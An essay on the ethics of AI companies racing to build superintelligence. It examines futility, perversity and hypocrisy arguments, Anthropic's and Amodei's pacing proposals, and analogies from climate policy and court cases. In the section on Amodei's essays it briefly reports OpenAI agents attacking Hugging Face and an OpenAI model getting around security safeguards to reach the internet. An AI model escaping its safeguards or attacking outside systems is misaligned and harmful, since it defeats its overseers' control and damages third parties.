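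Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, asks its employees whether the company's actions make sense given the goals they think it has. He adds that OpenAI once attracted talented people because it was a nonprofit. The comparison is unfair if Anthropic has better leaders, but its employees can't just assume it does, since OpenAI's early staff presumably trusted their leaders too.

### What would show a company that it should stop

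Bad news about AI does not necessarily weaken the perversity argument. Suppose researchers discover that superintelligence is much more dangerous than they thought, so that the careful company's risk rises from 10% to 40% and its rivals' from 20% to 50%, leaving the gap at 10 points. With a 30% chance of winning, the company can still say that its presence lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 points, even though that chance is now 47% before counting the effect of the extra speed. It might even say that its care matters more than ever. A company that reasons only about the gap will keep racing however high the absolute risk becomes, unless its advantage shrinks.

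A company that races because its rivals would do it worse should reconsider if it falls so far behind that it has little chance of finishing first, since its caution will then rarely decide the outcome. It should also reconsider if its rivals adopt equally good safeguards. That would be a success for a company that entered the race to improve the industry's standards, but it would also remove the reason for staying. Other grounds for reconsidering are signs that rivals speed up after each of its releases and a serious offer from them to pause together.

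A company can make its reasoning testable by writing down in advance how much safer than its rivals it thinks it is, why, and how small that advantage would have to become before it left the race. With the earlier figures of a 30% chance of winning and 1.5 points of added risk, the minimum advantage would be 5 points. Nobody can measure the gap precisely, but outside evaluators could compare the companies' safeguards, incident records and responses to warnings, and they would have less reason than the company's executives to conclude that it is safer.

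Anthropic might not stop even if it knew it should. Carlsmith thinks that at some point it may be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race on its own and work only on advocacy or on alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial momentum. A commenter asked whether investors would simply replace Amodei. Another contributor believed that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this. By late October 2026, Anthropic had filed to go public, which would give many more people a financial interest in its staying in the race.

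In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". This follows from the perversity argument itself. A company that races only because nobody has stopped its rivals should want somebody to stop them, and should accept being stopped along with them. If it resists laws that would bind every company equally, it helps preserve the conditions it cites as its excuse. Samin accuses Anthropic of doing this, partly because of its lukewarm attitude to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. But Anthropic told the state's governor in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably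 outweighed its costs, and Amodei has since proposed national legislation that would let the government block risky training.

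## The hypocrisy objection

Anyone who calls a race harmful and urges others to stop while still racing can be accused of hypocrisy, even a company that asks governments to slow everyone down, itself included. In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Kampmark (2026) asked why the people who now warn that AI could escape control, cripple the internet or even wipe out humanity had developed it. Coxon largely avoided the objection by resigning from Anthropic before he accused AI companies of recklessness. Amodei called for a slowdown four days later and went on running Anthropic.

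Philosophers disagree about what makes hypocrisy wrong. In *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, Shea lists several proposals, including deceit, a lack of seriousness about morality and disregard for other people's equal standing, and thinks they all face serious objections. A critic who accuses a participant in a race of hypocrisy could be making any of four charges: that the participant is insincere about the danger, exempts itself from its own rule, has lost the standing to blame its rivals, or undermines its advocacy by its example.

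### Four charges

Suppose an executive exaggerates the dangers of AI to impress investors. He is being dishonest, and nobody should rely on his warnings, but the race is as dangerous as it would be if he were sincere. His insincerity even weakens another complaint against him, because he is less reckless if he privately thinks the risk is tiny. Hypocrisy affects the case for restraint only indirectly. A company that invents its worries is unlikely to be unusually careful, so it can't justify racing by arguing that its rivals would be more careless.

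If a company's rule is that nobody may build dangerous AI, the rule covers the company too, so it must stop by its own standards. But it could also become consistent by giving up the rule, and the charge of hypocrisy doesn't show which it should do. Not every gap between words and deeds is a self-exemption, either. Isserow and Klein point out that people change their minds and sometimes give in to weakness of will. A smoker who tells children never to start, and admits that he ought to quit, applies the same rule to himself and breaks it.

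The charge of lost standing concerns who has the right to blame others. In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued that blame involves resentment or indignation as well as a judgment that somebody did wrong, and that people who direct these feelings at others commit themselves to examining their own conduct. In his view, a hypocrite violates the equal standing of persons by shielding himself from the disapproval he aims at others, as if his interest in avoiding it mattered more than theirs. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends a similar view, that hypocrites make exceptions for themselves and so deny the equality that gives anyone the right to blame. The philosopher Macalester Bell had argued in 2013 that a hypocrite's criticism can still be accurate and useful, and doubted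 that hypocrites lose the right to blame.

Even if Wallace is right, the charge of hypocrisy has limited consequences. Two equally reckless companies may lack the standing to blame each other, but both are still reckless. Hypocrites also lose only their standing to blame. A factory owner who pollutes a river can still give evidence about the pollution and vote for a law against it, and he can regain some standing by blaming himself as well.

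In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay about who may condemn terrorists, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a different way to lose standing. Critics may be unable to condemn an act because they helped bring it about, even if they have never done anything similar. This applies to a front-runner whose speed has pushed its rivals to hurry. It can regret their haste, but they can fairly point out that it contributed.

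Whether staying in the race undermines a company's advocacy for a pause is a question of fact, and the answer matters to the futility argument. If stopping first would improve the company's chance of securing a general pause, then its restraint does some good and premise 3 is false. But that gain has to outweigh the benefit of staying in the race. In the earlier example of a careful company with a 30% chance of winning the race, staying in lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, after allowing for the three months of safety work lost. If a pause law would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, stopping would have to make that law at least 15 percentage points more likely.

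### The rich egalitarian

The closest parallel in philosophy is *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich*, in which Cohen (2000) asked how people can believe in equality while enjoying high incomes and giving away very little. Cohen, who held a chair at Oxford, counted himself among them. He examined seven defences of this behaviour, and each has a counterpart in an AI race.

| A rich egalitarian's defence | The racing company's counterpart |
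|---|---|
| Favouring an equal society implies nothing about how to behave in an unequal one | Favouring a joint pause implies nothing about how to behave in a race |
| The real evil is a social division that charity cannot reduce | The real danger is the race, which one exit cannot end |
| Private giving cannot ensure that others have good lives | One company's restraint cannot ensure that anyone is safe |
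| One person's giving is a drop in the ocean | One company's research is a small part of the total |
| Justice is for the state to enforce | Governments should set the pace |
| The basic injustice is unequal power, which giving leaves in place | The basic problem is that nobody controls the race |
| Giving so much is too great a psychological burden | Leaving is too great a sacrifice |

The "drop in the ocean" defence is weak, because a gift helps the people who receive it however many others still need help. Someone who gives $10,000 to a good malaria charity barely changes world inequality but probably saves a couple of lives. Most of the other defences in the top half of the table have the same weakness. They show that private action would not achieve equality, but that is no reason to refuse the good it would do. Similarly, when five developers carry independent risks of 10%, one exit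 lowers the total risk by 6.6 percentage points, which is a benefit even though most of the danger remains.

The defence also applies to political campaigning, which its proponents would not want to give up. One person's campaign for higher taxes makes very little difference too, so an egalitarian who refuses to give for this reason has no reason to campaign either. Similarly, a company that thinks its lobbying is worthwhile even though it will probably fail can't dismiss restraint merely because rivals probably won't follow.

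But the company has an answer that the rich egalitarian lacks. If he gives a poor family $1,000, nobody is likely to take $1,000 away from them as a result. If a company gives up chips and researchers, however, its rivals may acquire both, which can wipe out the benefit of its sacrifice.

The defence that justice is a matter for the state has some merit. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1975 that governments may properly tax people to help the poor even when it would be unreasonable to expect those people to give as much voluntarily. Donors have no assurance that others will give too, and they fear falling behind those who don't. Nagel also thought that repeated voluntary sacrifices make "excessive demands on the will". A standing order at the bank would remove most of the burden on the will, but donors would still fall behind people who didn't give. A family may have to leave its neighbourhood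 if it alone gives, but could still afford a house there if everyone paid a tax.

An AI company faces a severe version of the same problem. A joint pause would leave the companies in roughly their present order, while a company that paused alone could lose its lead, investors and staff. It is therefore understandable for a company to be willing to sacrifice jointly but not alone. But this only justifies limiting how much it sacrifices alone. Someone who can't reasonably give away half of his income may still be able to give a tenth, and a company that can't reasonably drop out of the race may still be able to give up part of its lead.

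Cohen's own view was more demanding. He thought that egalitarians with more than they need should give away the excess themselves if the state is unlikely to redistribute it. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin makes a related argument from integrity about personal carbon emissions. Pleasants (2023), in *If You’re an Egalitarian … So What?*, takes up the complaint that Cohen's view asks too much. Macleod (2012), in *If You’re a Libertarian, How Come You’re So Rich?*, argues that the puzzle is easier to resolve with a more nuanced account of what being faithful to one's political principles requires. Neither point excuses an egalitarian who gives nothing.

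### "I will stop if the others do"

The main reply to the charge of self-exemption is that the company has only ever accepted a conditional rule, under which each party should stop racing if the others do. That rule applies to everyone equally, and a company that races while its rivals race is obeying it. The company would exempt itself only if it demanded that the others stop first and reserved the right to keep racing.

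The political theorist Adam Swift defended a similar position in *How Not to Be a Hypocrite* (2003), a book about parents who would like to abolish private schools. Swift argued that such parents can consistently send a child to one if the local state school is not good enough, but not just to give the child an advantage over other children. The reason for using the existing system matters, so a company that races to avoid a disaster is less open to the charge of hypocrisy than one that races to win.

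It is easy to say "I will stop if the others do" in a race where nobody stops. In the stag hunt described earlier, the promise is believable because a player whose rival restrains itself gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same player gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing, so it would be tempted to break its promise once its rival stopped. Until the rival stops, a player who makes the promise honestly will behave the same way as one who is hoping for the 4.

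There are at least four ways to tell them apart in advance.

A company that honestly intends to stop if its rivals do can state that condition publicly, in a form that others can check. The condition should specify which rivals have to stop, what they have to stop doing, who will verify it and how quickly the company will follow. "We will stop when it is responsible to do so" fails this test, because no event would oblige the company to act.

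Such a company should also support binding rules, including rules that would burden it. Suppose a law fines any player in the prisoner's dilemma 1.5 points for racing. Racing against a restrained rival now earns 2.5 points instead of 4, and racing against a racer earns −0.5 instead of 1, so restraint is best either way. Both players then get 3 points instead of the 1 they get from a joint race. Supporting this law shows that a player prefers joint restraint to a joint race, as the conditional promise implies, but it doesn't prove that the player has a conscience, since even a selfish player should welcome the law. Support is weaker evidence if the rules would burden rivals more than the company proposing them.

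The company should also avoid speeding up the race. Its excuse is that it has to keep up with others, which doesn't justify setting a faster pace.

Finally, a company that excuses its own racing because rivals would race anyway should be equally ready to excuse them. If Anthropic may race because OpenAI does, the same reasoning permits OpenAI to race. A company can still object to a rival's weaker safeguards, but that is not an objection to racing.

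A company that passes all four tests is not a hypocrite for racing. Racing may still be wrong, because a moral limit on one's own actions, if one exists, would apply to honest people too.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. It doesn't tell anyone to stop, so its signers are less exposed to the charge of hypocrisy than critics might expect. A person can consistently work on AI and ask for the means to slow its development.

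The request also fits the conditional rule, and the signers did not single out any rival for blame. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordination. The statement does well on the test of equal excuses.

It does less well on the others. The signers set no condition under which they or their employers would slow down, and they did not promise to use the tools once somebody had built them. An AI company gives up almost nothing by asking for research on how to pace the field. The signers also did not commit to stop speeding up AI research in the meantime, although the statement is about the danger of doing so. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, came closer to such a commitment when he commented that he wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily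 before the government got involved.

How much this matters depends on who signed. An engineer at Google can't set the company's pace, and her signature may be the most she can contribute short of resigning. Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, could each have attached a commitment to their signatures. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Google DeepMind also signed, and they have at least some influence over what their companies train next.

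### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two depended on others, and some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting training, so he was not asking rivals for something Anthropic refused to do.

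His November essay added proposals for legislation and some further steps by Anthropic. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require of everyone. The shorter wait would look like an exemption from a rule against racing, but it makes sense under a conditional rule, where a company does a little alone and offers to do more if others join.

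Amodei's conditions are harder to check. He wrote in the November essay that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise of unilateral restraint goes further than the conditional rule, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe. The delayed training run has the same problem. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic sets that standard and decides whether it has met it. In February 2026, the company also dropped an earlier public commitment to pause, so outsiders have some reason to want firmer terms.

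The embedded evaluators might help, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose severe fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be either outmatched by far better-paid staff or eager to join them. These worries about incentives are serious. Still, evaluators from METR, a research nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, reported that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen that finding, since it had just called for a slower pace.

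The evidence on binding rules is mixed. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make its competitors adopt practices it already follows. Some of the November proposals don't fit that description. Amodei wants government to be able to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he thinks complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A waiting period would probably also hurt the leading company most, since it would be holding back the most useful model.

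But six weeks earlier, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. The November essay may reflect what the company learned from the criticism, or it may be easier to be generous in an essay than in a bill. The version its lobbyists support in the next Congress will be better evidence of its position than either document.

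Anthropic does worst on the requirement not to speed up the race. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list Mowshowitz reproduces, identified conduct that seemed at odds with the company's warnings, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team designing its own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That clears him of saying one thing and then doing the opposite. But the race consists of this kind of ordinary business, and a company that has changed its mind about the pace can be expected to change some of its plans.

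He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the same year. These included supporting SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was politically risky, applying very strict filters against biological misuse, delaying a model called Mythos, and declining to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. This record is fairly strong evidence against the charge of insincerity. Even Karpf, a harsh critic, thinks Amodei believes what he writes. Karpf's complaint is about priorities, that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

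Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81 billion. They rose by almost 16% eleven days later, when Amodei announced the training delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would harm the company much.

The conditional rule can explain why Anthropic stays in the race, but not why it tries to lead, because a company in front isn't keeping up with anyone. Amodei's separate argument for leading is what he calls the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible, and that job candidates and customers then push other companies to adopt them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take much more interest in it. He acknowledges that this method also works, though less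 strongly, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that if Anthropic can influence others from second place, first place adds only some extra influence, which has to justify how much a leader speeds up the whole field.

Amodei treats American and Chinese developers differently when it comes to excusing rivals. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he noted that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and argued that every leading company should act as if the attack had been its own, rather than using it to criticize a competitor. OpenAI can claim the same understanding that Anthropic asks for. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Altman and Greg Brockman,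 OpenAI's president, published their own proposals for limits on the same day as Amodei's second essay.

Amodei is less accommodating towards China. He wants to coordinate with its government, but he also wants to keep the export controls that hold its companies back, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese developer could say, as he does, that it would stop if its rivals did. Amodei could reply that he objects to what an authoritarian government would do with the technology, which is a real difference and not a double standard about racing. But his position then combines an offer to stop if others do with a view about who should be ahead until that happens, and Chinese officials have no reason to share that view.

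### Does a bad example spoil good advice?

Most of the experimental evidence on whether people listen to those who don't follow their own advice comes from research on climate change. In *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) ran two large online surveys of Americans. Participants read descriptions of a climate researcher whose personal energy use varied between versions. They then rated the researcher's credibility and reported whether they intended to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. Participants found a researcher with a small carbon footprint more credible and were more inclined to follow the advice. The researcher's gender made little difference.

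The same team then asked whether a large footprint also damages support for public policies, which is closer to the situation of an executive calling for a law. According to Indiana University's *Study shows individual climate action boosts systemic change* (2019), 3,600 participants each read one of six policy proposals. Support was higher when the researcher advocating the policy had a low footprint. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints* reports that footprints "massively affect" credibility. In a second study, the damage was much smaller when the advocate had reduced a previously large footprint.

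These surveys measured what people said about an imaginary researcher they had just read about. A 2018 study in *Nature* by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues is stronger evidence because it measured actual behaviour. Volunteers in 58 American towns were encouraging their neighbours to install solar panels through a local programme. Those who had installed panels through it themselves recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't. The more enthusiastic volunteers may have been more likely both to buy panels and to persuade people, but follow-up survey experiments suggested that the example itself mattered. People took it as a sign that the volunteer really believed in solar panels.

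However, visible commitment doesn't always persuade. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* describes a large experiment in which scientists who joined protests against oil and gas drilling were no less credible than those who only endorsed them. But neither group did much to increase public support for climate policies.

The results are hard to apply to AI companies. A climate researcher who stops flying knows as much about the climate as before, but a company that stops training advanced models gradually loses its inside knowledge of them, and with it some of the authority that makes legislators listen. Its warnings would be easier to believe but less well informed. It also most needs to persuade rival executives and governments, who have more at stake than survey participants and better means of checking whether the company is right.

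The finding about reform is the most useful one for a company that has raced for years. It suggests that past racing need not permanently ruin the company's credibility if it visibly changes course. The experiments didn't test promises to change course later.

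## The same dispute in climate policy

People have argued about unilateral restraint for much longer in climate policy than in AI. A motorist says the planet will warm whether or not she drives, and a government says its country emits too little to matter. Both are claiming that their own contribution is small. A mining company that says someone else would sell the coal is claiming that other sellers would replace its output, which is closer to what AI companies say.

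### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He accepted that climate change is a grave problem and that the United States has a special duty to help deal with it. But he tried one moral principle after another and found none that showed the drive was wrong. He concluded that "we cannot claim to know that it is morally wrong" (quoted in Almassi).

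The Sunday drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, but an act can cause harm without being either. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth who joins in helps to kill the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong argued that the sixth person causes harm because they intend it and are doing something unusual, and that neither is true of the Sunday driver. He compared the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river already in flood.

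This explanation seems too generous. Someone who helped push just to get exercise, knowing about the passenger, would not intend the death but would still share the blame. An AI developer who intends no harm but believes that its work might kill everyone is in a similar position.

Sinnott-Armstrong also denied that it is always wrong to join a group whose acts together cause harm. He thought that if everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some people miss their flights, one more loud talker does nothing wrong. That is plausible for missed flights but much less so for deaths, as the case of the two hired killers suggested.

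In 2018, he and Ewan Kingston added that climate harm is emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole and cannot be divided among the parts. Vance (2025) quotes their comparisons: plucking one hair makes no difference to baldness, and no single molecule of oil causes part of the oil's sliminess. But a man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, so it is hard to believe that none of the lost strands contributed.

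Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, replied that each person's emissions may do harm and "certainly do expected harm". Weather is chaotic, so a slight change in the atmosphere today can lead to different storms decades from now. Nobody can know whether a particular drive will cause a deadly storm or prevent one. But more emissions make the climate more harmful overall, so adding emissions does harm on average, and a person who can't foresee the actual results should decide based on that average.

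Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimated that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by about half a year in total if the world responds fairly strongly to climate change, and by six or seven years if it responds very weakly. Assuming these are lifetime emissions of 1,200 tonnes, a pleasure drive that burns two gallons of petrol emits about 18 kilograms, and its share of the harm is between 4 and 50 minutes of somebody's life. This is a small harm, but it is a lot to impose on a stranger for fun.

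Budolfson defends the opposite view, that nobody has to make a sacrifice they know to be futile. This is very close to premise 4 of the futility argument. Broome could accept the principle but deny that giving up the drive is futile. They would then disagree partly about facts, such as whether the petrol one driver doesn't buy stays in the ground or goes to somebody else.

### What a herder owes

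*Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (Johnson, 2003) starts from Garrett Hardin's story of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all the milk and meat from it, while the damage to the grass is spread over everyone's animals. If there are 100 animals, she gains one animal's yield and loses about a hundredth of that. If she removes an animal, she bears the whole loss, and a neighbour can put another animal in its place.

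Johnson concluded that a herder has no duty to reduce her herd alone. The only reason to do so is to save the pasture, and her restraint can't reasonably be expected to save it. Her duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone, and to follow it once it exists, even when doing so is a burden and she suspects that a few others are cheating.

Johnson argues that organising is less futile than restraint, even though one person's campaign is also a small contribution, because nobody can take its benefits in the way that a neighbour can take the grass a herder leaves. In the herders' game, people can communicate only by using more or less of the pasture, and someone who merely cuts back accepts that limit. An organiser can also warn people, appeal to their interests and propose penalties.

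Johnson tested his view on a case in which people throw pebbles onto a pile that will eventually crush an innocent person, though no single pebble does any harm. He thought it would normally be wrong to throw one, mostly because people already share an understanding that they must not contribute to killing the innocent, whereas they have no such understanding about a newly threatened commons. But this reasoning makes a duty depend on whether enough people have recognised it. If most people saw nothing wrong with stoning, the victim would still die, and the case against throwing a pebble would seem just as strong.

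In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn reaches Johnson's conclusion in a way that avoids this difficulty. Johnson based the duty to organise on a general duty to promote the common good. Kahn adds that people must take reasonable precautions against harms they would otherwise contribute to, and that this requires them to try to establish a collective solution. A person who adds to the harm therefore has a stronger duty to organise than a bystander.

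Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson in 2010 with two arguments for cutting one's own emissions as well. The first is that someone who campaigns for lower emissions but makes no effort to lower her own has conflicting commitments, which integrity requires her to reconcile. The second, which draws partly on Confucian ideas about how people shape one another, is that personal choices can change what friends and neighbours regard as normal, so other people's behaviour is not independent of one's own.

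The second argument uses Johnson's own point about communication, since cutting back in public also sends a message. Johnson accepted in 2003 that lone cuts could keep up campaigners' spirits, show which alternatives work, and convince others of a campaigner's sincerity. He thought these were good reasons to cut back but did not create a duty to do so. If the evidence about solar panels and researchers' carbon footprints is right, however, campaigners who don't show their sincerity by cutting back will be less effective, so their duty to work for an agreement may require some restraint.

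### A country's small share

Most countries emit less than 2% of the world's greenhouse gases. Together, these countries emit roughly a third, so if each were excused because of its size, nobody would be responsible for a third of emissions. Large emitters could use the same excuse by counting each of their provinces separately.

The US Supreme Court considered the argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after the Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that any effect would be tiny because emissions in China and India were growing fast. The court held by five votes to four that Massachusetts could sue. The majority wrote that a domestic cut would "slow the pace of global emissions increases, no matter what happens elsewhere". Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that growth abroad would probably exceed any such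 cut many times over. Both statements can be true, because if emissions elsewhere rise by 10 units while American emissions fall by 1, the total rises by 9 instead of 10.

The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda* (2019), ordering the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Netherlands emits well under 1% of the world total. The court reasoned that the world can emit only a limited amount before warming becomes dangerous, and that every cut leaves more of that budget, so "no reduction is negligible". It added that if countries could excuse themselves by pointing to their small shares or to other countries' failures, each could easily escape its responsibility. Ruling out this defence, in the court's view, gives the best chance that all countries will do their part. This last argument is about the effects of a rule, so it would apply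 even if one country's cut achieved very little.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), brought by an association of older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights rejected what it called the "drop in the ocean" argument. The women had to show only that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that they would have been safe if Switzerland had acted. The court also held that each state's duty depends on its own capabilities rather than on what other states do.

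The International Court of Justice took a similar view in its non-binding advisory opinion of July 2025. It found that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can be responsible for its own part even though many others contributed. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA’s Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions* quotes the court's finding that the risks and damage "will escalate with every increment of global warming".

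These courts were interpreting statutes, treaties and rules about who may sue, so their decisions don't settle what morality requires. Their factual reasoning is more relevant here. They all relied on the fact that climate harm increases gradually with emissions, so even a partial cut reduces the harm.

### The American repeal

In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and repealed all its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) rests mainly on the claim that Congress never gave the agency the power to set such limits. It gives futility as a separate ground, in a section headed "Eliminating GHG Emissions From Motor Vehicles and Engines Would Be Futile".

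The EPA modelled what would happen if every car and truck in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases from its exhaust. It found that the world would be 0.013°C cooler in 2050 and 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be. Standards that halved those emissions would make it 0.019°C cooler in 2100. The agency called these effects trivial, noting that scientists can measure the global temperature in a given year only to within about 0.05°C. It concluded that keeping the standards would be unreasonable because their costs were certain and immense.

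The EPA's argument does not show futility in the sense of premise 2, which requires the harm to be just as large either way. The EPA doesn't argue that other countries would emit more if Americans emitted less. Its figures imply that ending these emissions would prevent about 3% of the warming it projects between 2027 and 2100. About 35 sources of that size would account for all the warming, and by the same reasoning each would be too small to regulate.

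It is also wrong to judge the difference by whether scientists could detect it in one year's temperature records, for the same reason that Glover's bandits could not excuse themselves by taking one bean from each bowl. Columbia Law School estimates that an extra 0.037°C would expose about 48 million more people to unprecedented heat. Only four countries emit more than American vehicles, which will emit 1.63 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2027. Using the EPA's own 2023 estimates of the damage per tonne, Columbia puts the damage from that year's emissions at about $415 billion.

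The agency's legal argument is stronger than its numerical one. It claims that emissions "contribute" to dangerous pollution, as the Clean Air Act requires, only if controlling them would make a material difference. It also says that *Massachusetts v. EPA* dealt with different arguments, about policy and efficiency. Columbia's analysis concedes that the court's remarks on small cuts concerned the right to sue, which may have a different threshold. But Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that Congress has never rejected the authority the agency claimed in 2009 and has built on it in later laws. In 2009 the EPA itself refused to make effectiveness a condition, reasoning that every source had to "do their part" to escape a collective action problem.

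On 18 February, 17 health and environmental groups and, separately, 18 young people asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the repeal (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). Many others followed, and by early December the court had not ruled. One dispute is over the futility figures. In a July motion quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton 2026), states, cities and environmental groups complained that the agency had first relied on a report by climate sceptics, then replaced it in the final rule with an analysis whose methods and data it had not disclosed before. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls this complaint trivial and suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president takes office.

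### Coal that someone else would mine

Fossil fuel producers say that if they leave coal or oil in the ground, customers will buy the fuel elsewhere and the emissions will be the same. Critics in Australia call this the drug dealer's defence. Courts there used to accept it. In 2015, for example, the Land Court of Queensland accepted that other coal would replace whatever Adani's Carmichael mine did not produce.

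In *Gloucester Resources* (2019), a court in New South Wales refused permission for a coking coal mine, partly because of its effects on the nearby town and partly because of its emissions. The company argued that steelmakers would get their coal from new mines in other countries instead. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no certainty that anyone would open such mines. He added that a hypothetical project elsewhere, with the same unacceptable effects, was no reason to approve a definite one. This second point would apply even if such mines were likely, and it resembles the view that what others might do doesn't excuse one's own wrongdoing.

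Queensland's Land Court changed course in *Waratah Coal* (2022). It recommended refusing a mine whose coal would have released about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it did not accept that the mine would leave global emissions unchanged.

The economic objection to complete replacement is that total consumption falls when one producer withdraws. The price rises a little, so other producers supply more, but customers also buy less. An American appeals court relied on this reasoning in *WildEarth Guardians* (2017). The government had assumed that refusing to lease two billion tons of coal in Wyoming would have no effect on how much coal people burned, and the court called that assumption irrational. In 2020, another appeals court rejected what was in effect a perversity argument. The government had claimed that blocking an offshore oil project in Alaska would raise emissions because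 foreign producers with lower standards would replace the oil, but it had left out the fall in foreign consumption that a higher price would cause.

In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that before a council approves an oil well, it must consider the emissions from burning the oil. The leading judgment cited an estimate that for each barrel left undeveloped in one region, the world consumes 0.2 to 0.6 barrels less in the long term. On that estimate, oil from elsewhere would replace 40% to 80% of what was left undeveloped. Burning 100 million barrels releases about 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company that gave up that much oil would reduce the world's emissions by 9 to 26 million tonnes on the same estimate.

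The US Supreme Court departed from this trend in 2025, when it held in *Seven County* that an agency reviewing a railway for crude oil did not have to study the effects of drilling and refining the oil. American courts may therefore have fewer occasions to examine claims about replacement. Also, most of these cases concern what officials must consider before approving a project, and an official who has honestly counted the emissions can often still approve it.

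### How much of a cut leaks away

A country's emission cuts can cause emissions to rise elsewhere. Economists call this leakage and measure it as a percentage of the cuts. If a country cuts 100 million tonnes and emissions in other countries rise by 15 million tonnes as a result, leakage is 15%, and the world's emissions still fall by 85 million tonnes. At that rate, a cut that costs $50 a tonne at home costs about $59 for each tonne by which the world's emissions fall.

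Leakage happens in two main ways. Factories that face a carbon price may lose business to foreign competitors that don't. And when a large economy burns less oil and coal, world prices fall, which encourages everyone else to burn more. Because of this second effect, Johnson's claim that one person's lower emissions give nobody else an incentive to emit more isn't quite true.

Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found that estimates of leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper used past changes in energy prices instead of simulations and found a higher average, about 25%. Studies of the European Union's carbon market have found little sign that it drove factories abroad. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the carbon price was low for years and the EU gave the most exposed industries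 free permits.

Individual cases can be much worse than the average. Making a tonne of aluminium emits about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide with hydropower and 16 or more with coal power. If a strict climate policy closed a hydropowered smelter and a coal-powered one replaced all of its production, leakage would be 400%.

| What an agent gives up | Replacement | What remains of a cut of 100 |
|---|---|---|
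| A country's emissions, typical estimate | 15% | 85 |
| Oil production, low estimate of replacement | 40% | 60 |
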